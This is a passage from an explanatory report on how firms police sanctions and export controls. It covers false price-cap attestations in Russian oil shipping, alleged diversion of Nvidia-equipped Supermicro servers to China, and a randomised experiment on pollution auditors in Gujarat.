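They couldn't match each sale to a voyage. Their price records covered 61.7 million barrels, while the voyages carried 73.0 million, and some of the insurance information may have been out of date. But even if all the barrels without a price record sold below the cap and travelled on Western-covered ships, along with the few recorded below $60, roughly 23 million of the 37 million barrels on covered ships would still have sold above the cap.

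A follow-up study reached a similar figure for January to April. Global Trade Review's *Western involvement in Russian oil trade “significant” despite price cap* reports that at least 24 million barrels were sold for more than $60 each and travelled on ships subject to the cap. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that buyers had falsified the records they gave to shipping and insurance companies.

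At Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports, by contrast, almost all the crude in the first quarter sold below $60. Insurers had little to do with this. Most European buyers had stopped buying, and the Indian buyers who replaced them could demand large discounts, so the market price was already below the cap. Sales from these ports did not really test the declarations until prices rose.

Oil prices had risen by September 2023, when the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List tracked 300 tankers at eight Russian export ports. *Shipowners and insurers rely on unscrutinised attestations* reports that Western insurers had received documents for 137 of them, or 46%, indicating compliance with the cap. Yet market assessments put oil prices $22 a barrel above the limit. The newspaper compared the declarations with market prices rather than invoices, so this doesn't prove that any particular document was false.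 But a seller who respected the cap would have given up about $16 million on a cargo of 733,000 barrels, and it is hard to believe that many did so.

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organisation, later identified eight tankers with British insurance that it found had carried crude above the cap between October and December 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK-insured tankers allegedly ship Russian oil above price cap violating EU/G7 sanctions* (2024). CREA estimated that this earned Russia an extra £87 million.

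### The insurers' reply

Insurers doubted the declarations from early on. "We're reliant on a piece of paper," Mike Salthouse of the insurer NorthStandard told a conference in April 2023, according to Insurance Journal, and he found it very difficult to have any real confidence in it. Lars Lange, who headed an international association of marine insurers, asked what he should do with a compliant attestation when he knew something different was happening in the background. Oil at Kozmino was then trading at about $71 a barrel, above the $60 cap.

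In March 2024 the International Group told a British parliamentary inquiry that a trader's attestation was "merely a self-declaration" and that neither the insurers nor the shipowners could check the price. It argued that governments should pay more attention to the traders. It objected to becoming "an extended arm of enforcement" when its clubs had no legal powers to investigate, and noted that nobody had yet accused a club of wrongdoing.

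The International Group also estimated that about 800 tankers had left its clubs as a direct result of the cap. It warned that further duties on Western companies would drive away more.

The Maritime Executive's *International Group* reports that some insurers turned down Russian cargoes that appeared to comply with the cap, because the rules didn't make clear how to check an attestation. The safe harbour was supposed to prevent such over-compliance, but vague duties to investigate partly undermined it.

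### A declaration for every voyage

A seller could evade the cap even when the invoice showed a permitted oil price, because the cap applied only to the oil, not to shipping. It could charge $60 a barrel for the oil and recover another $13 through an inflated shipping bill. From the start, the US Treasury had told companies to invoice shipping and insurance separately, at commercially reasonable rates. But an insurer that received one general declaration a year would have no reason to see those bills.

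In December 2023 the coalition announced two changes to make this harder. Shipowners and insurers would have to receive an attestation for every voyage. Companies that knew the shipping and other costs would have to list them separately and pass the list on when asked. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024) explains that American companies had to meet the new requirements to keep their safe harbour. West P&I, one of the insurers, applied the changes from 20 February 2024, according to its notice to members, *Price Cap Attestations* (Davies, 2024).

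An attestation for each voyage is more useful than an annual promise because the signer describes a cargo that already exists, and an investigator can compare the declared price with the market price at the time of loading. The list of costs is a weaker safeguard, because it comes from the same traders who may have lied about the price. Another weakness is that an insurer may receive the attestation up to 30 days after loading, when a tanker on a short route has already delivered its oil.

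Even so, the new rules seem to have had an effect. In February 2024 only 39% of tankers calling at Russian ports had insurance from the International Group, according to Lloyd's List's *Record volumes of Russian oil shipped outside the West’s reach*. That was the lowest share since the cap began 14 months earlier, and the newspaper linked the fall to the new attestations and closer scrutiny by regulators.

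The fall in the Western share is partly a success. Shipowners who obey the rules have to stop carrying Russian oil when it sells above the cap, so better compliance should reduce that share. But the oil still reached its buyers. The new rules probably made the remaining declarations more honest while reducing the share of Russian oil they covered.

### The shadow fleet

The shadow fleet, or dark fleet, consists of tankers that carry sanctioned oil without relying on Western companies. Definitions of the fleet and estimates of its size vary. Lloyd's List's *Insurers tell UK government that oil price cap is ‘increasingly unenforceable’* defines a dark fleet tanker as one that is at least 15 years old, has hidden owners, works only in sanctioned oil trades and uses deceptive practices. In 2023 the Kyiv School of Economics counted 143 shadow tankers in the Russian trade, while S&P Global, a data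 company, counted 443.

Such ships can legally carry Russian oil at any price if they have no connection with a country that enforces the cap. Without mainstream insurance, however, it may be unclear who would pay for a spill. Of the 143 tankers in the smaller estimate, 105 were at least 15 years old.

The estimate of 800 departures comes from insurers with an interest in blaming the cap. Some owners may have left because they refused the paperwork, while others may have sold ageing tankers at good prices to buyers who wanted them for Russian oil. Still, the scale of displacement is much greater than in the earlier cases. Launderers who moved to TD Bank and cigarette sellers who moved to UPS were still using companies that American authorities could punish, whereas a tanker that leaves a British insurer for a Russian one is beyond the coalition's direct control.

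### Revenue, visibility and displacement

Insurers couldn't see the price of an individual cargo, but they knew enough to be suspicious, because the market price at Kozmino was public. In early 2023, an insurer that knew only the port and the date could have guessed that a cargo was priced above the cap and been right about 19 times in 20. The lack of cargo prices explains why insurers couldn't prove which declarations were false, but not why they accepted so many from a port where most were probably false.

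Insurers may rely on declarations partly because refusing cover would lose them the shipowner's premium. Unusually, the clubs' customers also control them. Each club is a not-for-profit association that its shipowner and charterer members own or manage, with a board they elect. A club has no outside shareholders pressing for profit, but if it demands invoices, it must demand them from the people who choose its board.

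This conflict was probably weaker than at UPS. An insurer's premium doesn't rise when a cargo sells for $73 instead of $60, so the insurer gets no share of the $9.5 million. Club members also share one another's losses, so honest owners have a reason to want dishonest ones to leave. The clubs publicly asked governments to investigate traders, and some insurers refused business that looked lawful. The clubs may also have wanted lighter duties to keep their members, but no internal messages like those at TD Bank or UPS have emerged.

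Shipowners probably had a stronger conflict of interest. An owner needs an attestation to accept a voyage and earn the freight, and one who asks the charterer awkward questions may lose the job to another tanker.

The main fault in the cap's design in 2023 was that governments required companies that couldn't see the price to refuse cargoes, then protected them if they held a signed form. Even an insurer with no interest in the premium therefore had little reason to investigate. Hilgenstock and colleagues recommended that officials audit attestations where the risk was highest. Officials could have demanded the invoices for Kozmino cargoes, much as New York's agreement required UPS to open parcels from suspicious shippers. Traders would still have deceived some officials with forged invoices, but signing a form would no longer have been enough.

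Even good audits can have only a limited effect when Russia can move refused cargoes to other tankers. In early 2023 about half of Kozmino's oil still travelled on tankers with Western owners or insurers, so stricter checks could have affected a large share of it. As Russia gained access to more shadow tankers, refusing a cargo became less likely to stop it.

The sanctions may still have had some effect despite these weaknesses. Russia's earnings from oil exports fell by 29% between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. But Hilgenstock and colleagues attributed the large discounts on Russian crude to Europe's refusal to buy it, rather than to the price cap. In 2024 the British think tank RUSI told the parliamentary inquiry that the cap was working better than sceptics suggested, according to Lloyd's List's *‘Leaky’ Russia oil price cap being ‘breached left and right’*.

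### A lower cap and a delayed ban

Britain and the EU lowered the crude cap to $47.60 in September 2025, and by July 2026 the EU's cap was $44. The EU had tied its cap to the market price by a formula, and war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices. Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026) explained that the cap would have risen automatically to $58 without a new agreement. On 23 July member states agreed to freeze it at $44 for 12 months instead. With the cap frozen, the reward for a false declaration increases whenever the market price rises.

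The EU's 20th package of sanctions, adopted on 23 April 2026, also created the legal basis for a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil. Once in force, the ban would forbid European companies to carry or insure this oil, whatever its price. Member governments, acting through the Council of the EU, will decide when it starts. Mondaq's *Sanctions Tracker* explains that they must first coordinate with the G7 and the other countries that enforce the cap.

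The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Greece and Malta, where shipping is a major industry, had worried that a ban without the G7's support would harm their economies. Their fear was reasonable, since shipowners elsewhere could take the business. But it also shows a conflict of interest among governments, because countries that earn money from shipping were helping to decide how strictly the EU should regulate it.

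The same problem arose over the 21st package in July. New Vision's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions* (2026) reports that the final obstacle disappeared when Greece won an exemption that let one of its shipping companies keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas from the Arctic.

A complete ban would make the insurers' job easier because they would only need to know whether the oil was Russian, not what it cost. A tanker's route often reveals where its oil came from. Some traders would try to disguise the origin by moving oil between ships at sea, but a signed statement about the price would no longer make a Russian cargo acceptable. But Europe would give up its remaining influence over the price, and more tankers would probably join the shadow fleet.

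The EU is putting more pressure on the companies that replaced Western ones. By April 2026 it had imposed sanctions on 632 vessels, and it made checks compulsory when owners sell tankers, to keep more of them out of the shadow fleet. In July it added 41 vessels, including, for the first time, ships that refuel shadow tankers (The Maritime Executive, *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*). In November it added 113 people and organisations to its sanctions list. One was Balance Insurance, a Moscow company that the EU accused of insuring a tanker already under sanctions (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*).

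Western companies are still involved in a substantial part of the trade. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60%, and other shadow tankers carried 3%. The 37% isn't directly comparable with the 39% from February 2024, which was a share of tankers rather than of oil and counted only those with International Group insurance.

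Russia is also bringing more of the shadow fleet under its own flag. In October 2026, 62 Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil, up from 20 tankers and 6% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of shadow vessels using false flags fell from 112 to 40. Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude in October, the most in any month since at least January 2022. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced $30 cap on crude, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by a quarter that month. But most of the oil now travels on tankers whose owners and insurers don't need price declarations.

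## Nvidia and Supermicro: chip and server sellers checking where their products go

A company that sells computers for AI is better placed to check where its products go than an oil tanker's insurer, which never handles the oil or sees the invoice. The seller builds each machine, gives it a serial number and can ask to inspect it after delivery. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use, and Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, builds them into servers. US prosecutors allege that one of Supermicro's largest customers bought about $2.5 billion of servers and secretly sent large numbers of them to China, while Supermicro's inspectors counted worthless replicas.

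### What the export rules ask of a seller

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that polices exports, has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A licence is also required for servers that contain the chips and for goods re-exported from other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. A server that travels from California to China through Taiwan and Malaysia therefore needs a licence. In October 2023 BIS extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

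Until November 2026, however, a seller generally needed no licence to supply a genuine local buyer in Malaysia or Singapore. A smuggler only had to find a company there that would claim to be keeping the servers, and the seller had to judge whether the claim was true.

BIS publishes a list of red flags for sellers, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, or a customer who is vague about a product's destination or turns down routine installation and maintenance. A seller that sees no red flags may generally rely on what the buyer tells it. If there are red flags, the seller must ask questions, and it should hold the shipment or consult BIS if the answers don't settle the matter.

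The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding bad news. For instance, a company shouldn't tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will end up. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren point out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that self-blinding gives a company no protection and would count against it in an enforcement case. The rules define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A company can owe a civil penalty even without such knowledge, as FedEx learned.

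### Who can see what

A chip usually passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and each has different information:

| Company | What it usually knows | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Who buys its chips, and how many | Who ends up with a server that another company builds |
| Server maker | The buyer, the declared user and each server's serial number | Whether the servers stay where the buyer says they are |
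| Distributor or reseller | Who placed the order and where the boxes went first | Where the boxes go next |
| Data centre | Which machines are in its racks | Whom a tenant is really working for |

The final buyer knows most about where the servers are going and has the most reason to lie about it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when senators questioned him in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

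Nvidia has a power over its supply chain that UPS never had over its shippers. The server makers and data centres that use Nvidia's chips depend on it more than shippers depended on UPS, so it could require them to keep records, allow inspections and refuse particular buyers. Nvidia resembles the enforcer-firms that Van Loo described, except that the companies it would police are also its customers.

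### The $2.5 billion indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw denies the charges, and the account below is the prosecution's.

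Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled these in the United States and sent them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a firm figure for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the total was at least $510 million.

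In January 2025 the US government announced new limits on chip exports, due to start on 13 May. Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). In March the executive sent him a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned". Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

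Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. They allege that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, and that he arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Supermicro to carry out an inspection in late 2024.

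A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working dummy servers in Supermicro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

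In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to make its own inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun then answered the officer's questions under the name "Michael", posing as an employee of Company-1's law firm.

The August audit seems to have involved little more than counting boxes. Trying to switch on a few of the servers would have revealed that they were fakes. Keeping them in warehouses was also suspicious, because servers make no money in storage. In another order from the period, Nvidia-equipped servers cost about $266,000 each. At that price, Company-1 would have been storing about $560 million of servers.

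So far Sun is the only defendant whose guilt is settled. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement, dated 12 November, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Sun's plea supports the claim that a smuggling scheme existed, but the government must still prove Liaw's part in it.

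### Who gained inside Supermicro

Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argues that the three men deceived the company. Supermicro said in August 2026 that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company also dismissed several employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. But *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a grand jury has subpoenaed the company about its compliance programme as well as Liaw.

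If the allegations are true, colleagues whose job was to bring in business deceived Supermicro's compliance team. Like the account executives at UPS, they were closest to the customer and had the most to lose from a proper check. Unlike UPS, which let its sales staff do the screening, Supermicro had a separate team that tried to stop the shipments. The weak point was that executives outside that team could apparently get its holds lifted and influence the choice of auditor.

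Supermicro's compliance also lacked independence at the top. Until he lost the compliance role, David Weigand was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, so he was responsible for the company's financial results while overseeing rules that could reduce its sales. Prosecutors haven't accused him of anything. After the arrests, Supermicro made its head of trade compliance, DeAnna Luna, acting chief compliance officer.

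Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in financial year 2024, when it brought in $99.7 million, about 0.7% of Supermicro's reported revenue of roughly $15 billion. Its purchases in 2024 and 2025 averaged $1.25 billion a year, equal to nearly 6% of Supermicro's revenue of about $22 billion in financial year 2025.

Suppose Supermicro made a 10% profit on these sales, or $250 million. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of goods to China. A penalty of twice the value of the goods would be $5 billion for Supermicro's sales. In the break-even model, a company expecting that penalty would gain from the sales only if it thought its chance of being caught was below 5%.

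Supermicro might have expected a much smaller penalty, given its own history. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid three US agencies a total of $454,727. The sentencing memo described the fines as "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

Even without a fine, Supermicro's shareholders lost about $6 billion when the shares fell 33% on the day after prosecutors announced the charges. That estimate is based on roughly 600 million shares, and it is more than 20 times the assumed profit. Shareholders who had understood the risk would have wanted the sales stopped. This makes it more likely that the conflict was between the company and some of its executives than between the company as a whole and the public.

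### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing the B300, a more advanced Nvidia chip. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China. The accused include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors called the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. No court has yet tested the charges.

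On paper, Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary had strict controls on who could buy its B300 servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, it sold them only to buyers on an approved list, who each had to sign an agreement not to pass them on to forbidden customers. An order for eight or more triggered an on-site inspection.

Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading firm, allegedly got onto the approved list and declared that it would use all 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered the servers through Albatron Technology, one of Supermicro's distributors, and this indirect order limited what Supermicro itself examined. According to the report, the scheme "defeated from the inside" a system meant to track every unit.

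Supermicro had said in July that it was cooperating with the investigation and wasn't its target. It argued that any misconduct was the work of individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro*). It said something similar about Liaw. Similar allegations about a second group of employees suggest that the company trusted the people handling large orders too much. The case also raises the possibility that Nvidia's own staff helped buyers get past the checks, which Nvidia can't blame on a complicated supply chain.

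### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

In May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack. He also said the countries and companies buying Nvidia's products knew the rules and "monitor themselves very carefully".

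Banks and Warren argue that Jensen Huang's remarks contradicted what people already knew. Singapore was investigating possible diversion, and Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen by more than 3,000% in a year. That rise should prompt questions, though it doesn't prove smuggling, because Malaysia was also building data centres. According to the indictment of Liaw, more than $500 million worth of servers were on their way to China in the weeks around Huang's remarks.

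The two senators concluded that BIS can no longer take the word of executives who stand to gain when it grants a licence. They asked for a pause in licences for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia until officials had checked the buyers in person. They also argued that if Nvidia couldn't stop buyers elsewhere from passing chips to China, it probably couldn't control the use of chips it sold there directly.

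US prosecutors say that three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, tried to buy servers for China through a supposed customer in Thailand. One order was for 232 servers worth $61.8 million. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* infers that the server maker involved was Supermicro and the chip company was Nvidia. In January 2024 the server maker became suspicious because a company in China was copied into the emails but the Thai buyer wasn't. The chip company's employees also had doubts. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money it had received.

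English allegedly tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company, and that deal also failed. An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the case showed "our due diligence process works well". As of May 2026, prosecutors had until June to bring formal charges, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

This is evidence in Nvidia's favour, because the sellers gave up a large order when they could have accepted the Thai company's paperwork. It shows that the checks can work, but not how often they do. The men were outsiders with a clumsy story, whereas Company-1, an established customer with a board member allegedly on its side, kept buying for two years. The checks may work well against strangers but poorly against important customers, as one would expect if revenue affected how strictly sellers applied them.

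### Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, are harder to defend. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. Three weeks before that transfer, the United States had barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and its main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba.

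A new owner, an inexperienced buyer and orders far beyond the buyer's means are standard warning signs. They gave Nvidia good reason to investigate Megaspeed before approving it. They don't prove that Megaspeed broke the law, and it may have had an innocent explanation for each.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the "no evidence" remark, because of what happened during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips after that from other companies that had bought them. Nvidia might have been able to stop this displacement, since those suppliers depended on it for chips.

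Jensen Huang argued that he couldn't be held responsible for whom his customers sold to. In his written evidence, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them to China or would do so. This wording is narrower than the legal test. Under the export rules, a company that is aware of a high probability that a customer is diverting chips is treated as knowing it, even if the company doesn't believe it.

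Revenue isn't the only possible reason for leniency.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had a new committee on national security and export controls. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

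McGuire sees a "massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and a warning about handing enforcement to private companies. The failure is clear enough from the Megaspeed record, but its cause is less certain. Nobody has published internal messages showing that Nvidia's staff recognised Megaspeed as a front and kept it as a customer for the money, much as TD Bank's salespeople valued a suspicious customer's cash. The Senate committee's chair, Tim Scott, said the committee would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, so any such evidence may yet appear.

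### How much money was at stake for Nvidia

Nvidia's sales figures don't reliably show where its chips go. In the financial year ending January 2025, it reported revenue of about $130.5 billion, including $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong and $23.7 billion from Singapore. But it told investors that many customers use Singapore only for invoicing, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. The regional totals don't show how much revenue came from buyers who diverted chips, and a large figure for Singapore isn't evidence of smuggling.

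The known cases are small relative to Nvidia's total revenue. If Company-1's entire $2.5 billion had gone to Nvidia in that one year, it would have been 1.9% of revenue, and Nvidia received only part of the price of each server. Refusing Company-1 might have cost Nvidia even less, because while customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell a refused buyer's share to another customer. A parcel carrier with empty space in its vans cannot replace lost business this way.

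Nvidia probably had more money at stake in the export rules than in sales to smugglers. If executives had admitted in May 2025 that smuggling was widespread, they would have strengthened the case for limiting sales to all of Southeast Asia, including sales to honest customers. The company therefore had a reason to play down the problem even if it earned little from smugglers.

Others further along the chain made more from each diverted server. Company-1 and the brokers could resell it to Chinese buyers who had few legal ways to get one. In the Thai case, Kelly allegedly wrote of millions in profit on each order. Nvidia argues that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for smuggled systems. The lack of support must make the systems worth less, but buyers evidently still wanted them.

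### The US government's share

The U.S. government also has money at stake. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. His administration chose to collect this share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

On $10 billion of sales, the charge would raise $2.5 billion, more than five times the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in financial year 2027. The officials who decide on licences work for an administration that benefits when they approve a sale, though they don't keep the money themselves. But the charge also gives the government another reason to stop chips being smuggled into China, because it collects nothing on them.

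The charge has the opposite effect on Nvidia. If Nvidia can't pass the cost on, it keeps $75 of every $100 when it sells an H200 openly to China, but the full $100 when it sells one to a company in Singapore, whatever that company does with it afterwards. Nvidia would then have slightly less reason to ask buyers in Singapore what they plan to do with the chips.

The administration's ties to Nvidia go beyond revenue. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump telephoned Jensen Huang twice while Huang was briefly out of his job in 2026. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

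### Licences for five countries

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The same rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent remotely.

The licence moves the decision on whether to ship from the seller to the government. Supermicro's compliance team previously had to resist a senior colleague to stop a shipment to Company-1. Such a shipment now can't lawfully leave until BIS approves it, so officials can inspect the buyer's data centre before the servers arrive instead of months later, when the servers may already be gone.

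But BIS will still depend on documents that buyers and sellers provide, and Company-1 allegedly had false leases ready for anyone who asked. Smugglers can also switch to countries that aren't on the list. Within the United States, the rules don't forbid sales of AI chips to Chinese firms. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

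Licensing also takes staff. BIS has received an extra $44 million to combat illegal exports, and the 2027 request would roughly double the number of people working on export controls, to 1,077. Without more staff, officials would have to choose between long delays for lawful buyers and quick approvals based on paperwork.

### Proving where a chip is

A chip that could report its location would make it much harder to fool an inspector with a replica. The Chip Security Act, one of several export-control bills before Congress in May 2026, would require sellers to add location checks to controlled chips and to tell BIS about signs of diversion.

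The most commonly proposed method relies on the speed of a signal. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

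A slow answer or no answer would help inspectors decide where to look, but neither proves that anyone has moved the chip. The network may be busy, and some lawful customers keep their computers off the internet for security. The dummy servers in Company-1's warehouses had no working chips, so none of the 2,107 could have answered.

Nvidia opposes making such controls compulsory in hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building hidden access or a remote off-switch into chips would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He distinguished this from optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia also worries about losing foreign buyers' trust. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask about possible secret access to its chips.

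A location check needs only a reliable key and a way to send short messages. It doesn't need an off-switch, to which there is a serious objection. It also reduces privacy only slightly if it reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the work the chip is doing. Protecting the key is the harder technical problem, because a smuggler who copied it could answer the check from a computer in Singapore while the real chip ran in China.

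Nvidia has developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which Jensen Huang says can help detect and prevent smuggling. It will help less if customers can refuse to run it, because smugglers would refuse. Nvidia could make running it a condition of sale and treat any refusal as a sign of possible smuggling.

Location data would also make it harder for Nvidia to repeat that it had no evidence of diversion if its own system showed that thousands of chips had stopped reporting their location a month after delivery. A company worried about liability or tighter export rules might prefer not to collect the data or look at it closely. Congress could remove that temptation by requiring the results to go directly to BIS as well as to the seller.

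## Experiments that changed who pays the inspector, and rewards for insiders

The people who inspected Supermicro's customer worked for Supermicro, which stood to lose billions of dollars in orders if they found anything wrong. The case can't show how they would have behaved if somebody else had chosen and paid them. A two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, gives the most direct evidence on that question.

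### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit in three different seasons and measure the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, they can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike them off for false reports.

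In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

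- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

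Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with the truth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that were really just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

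The new system cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Auditors probably favoured figures just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) because a narrow pass looks more believable than one far below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. Any difference in the quality of the firms that joined the new system therefore doesn't explain the result.

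About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

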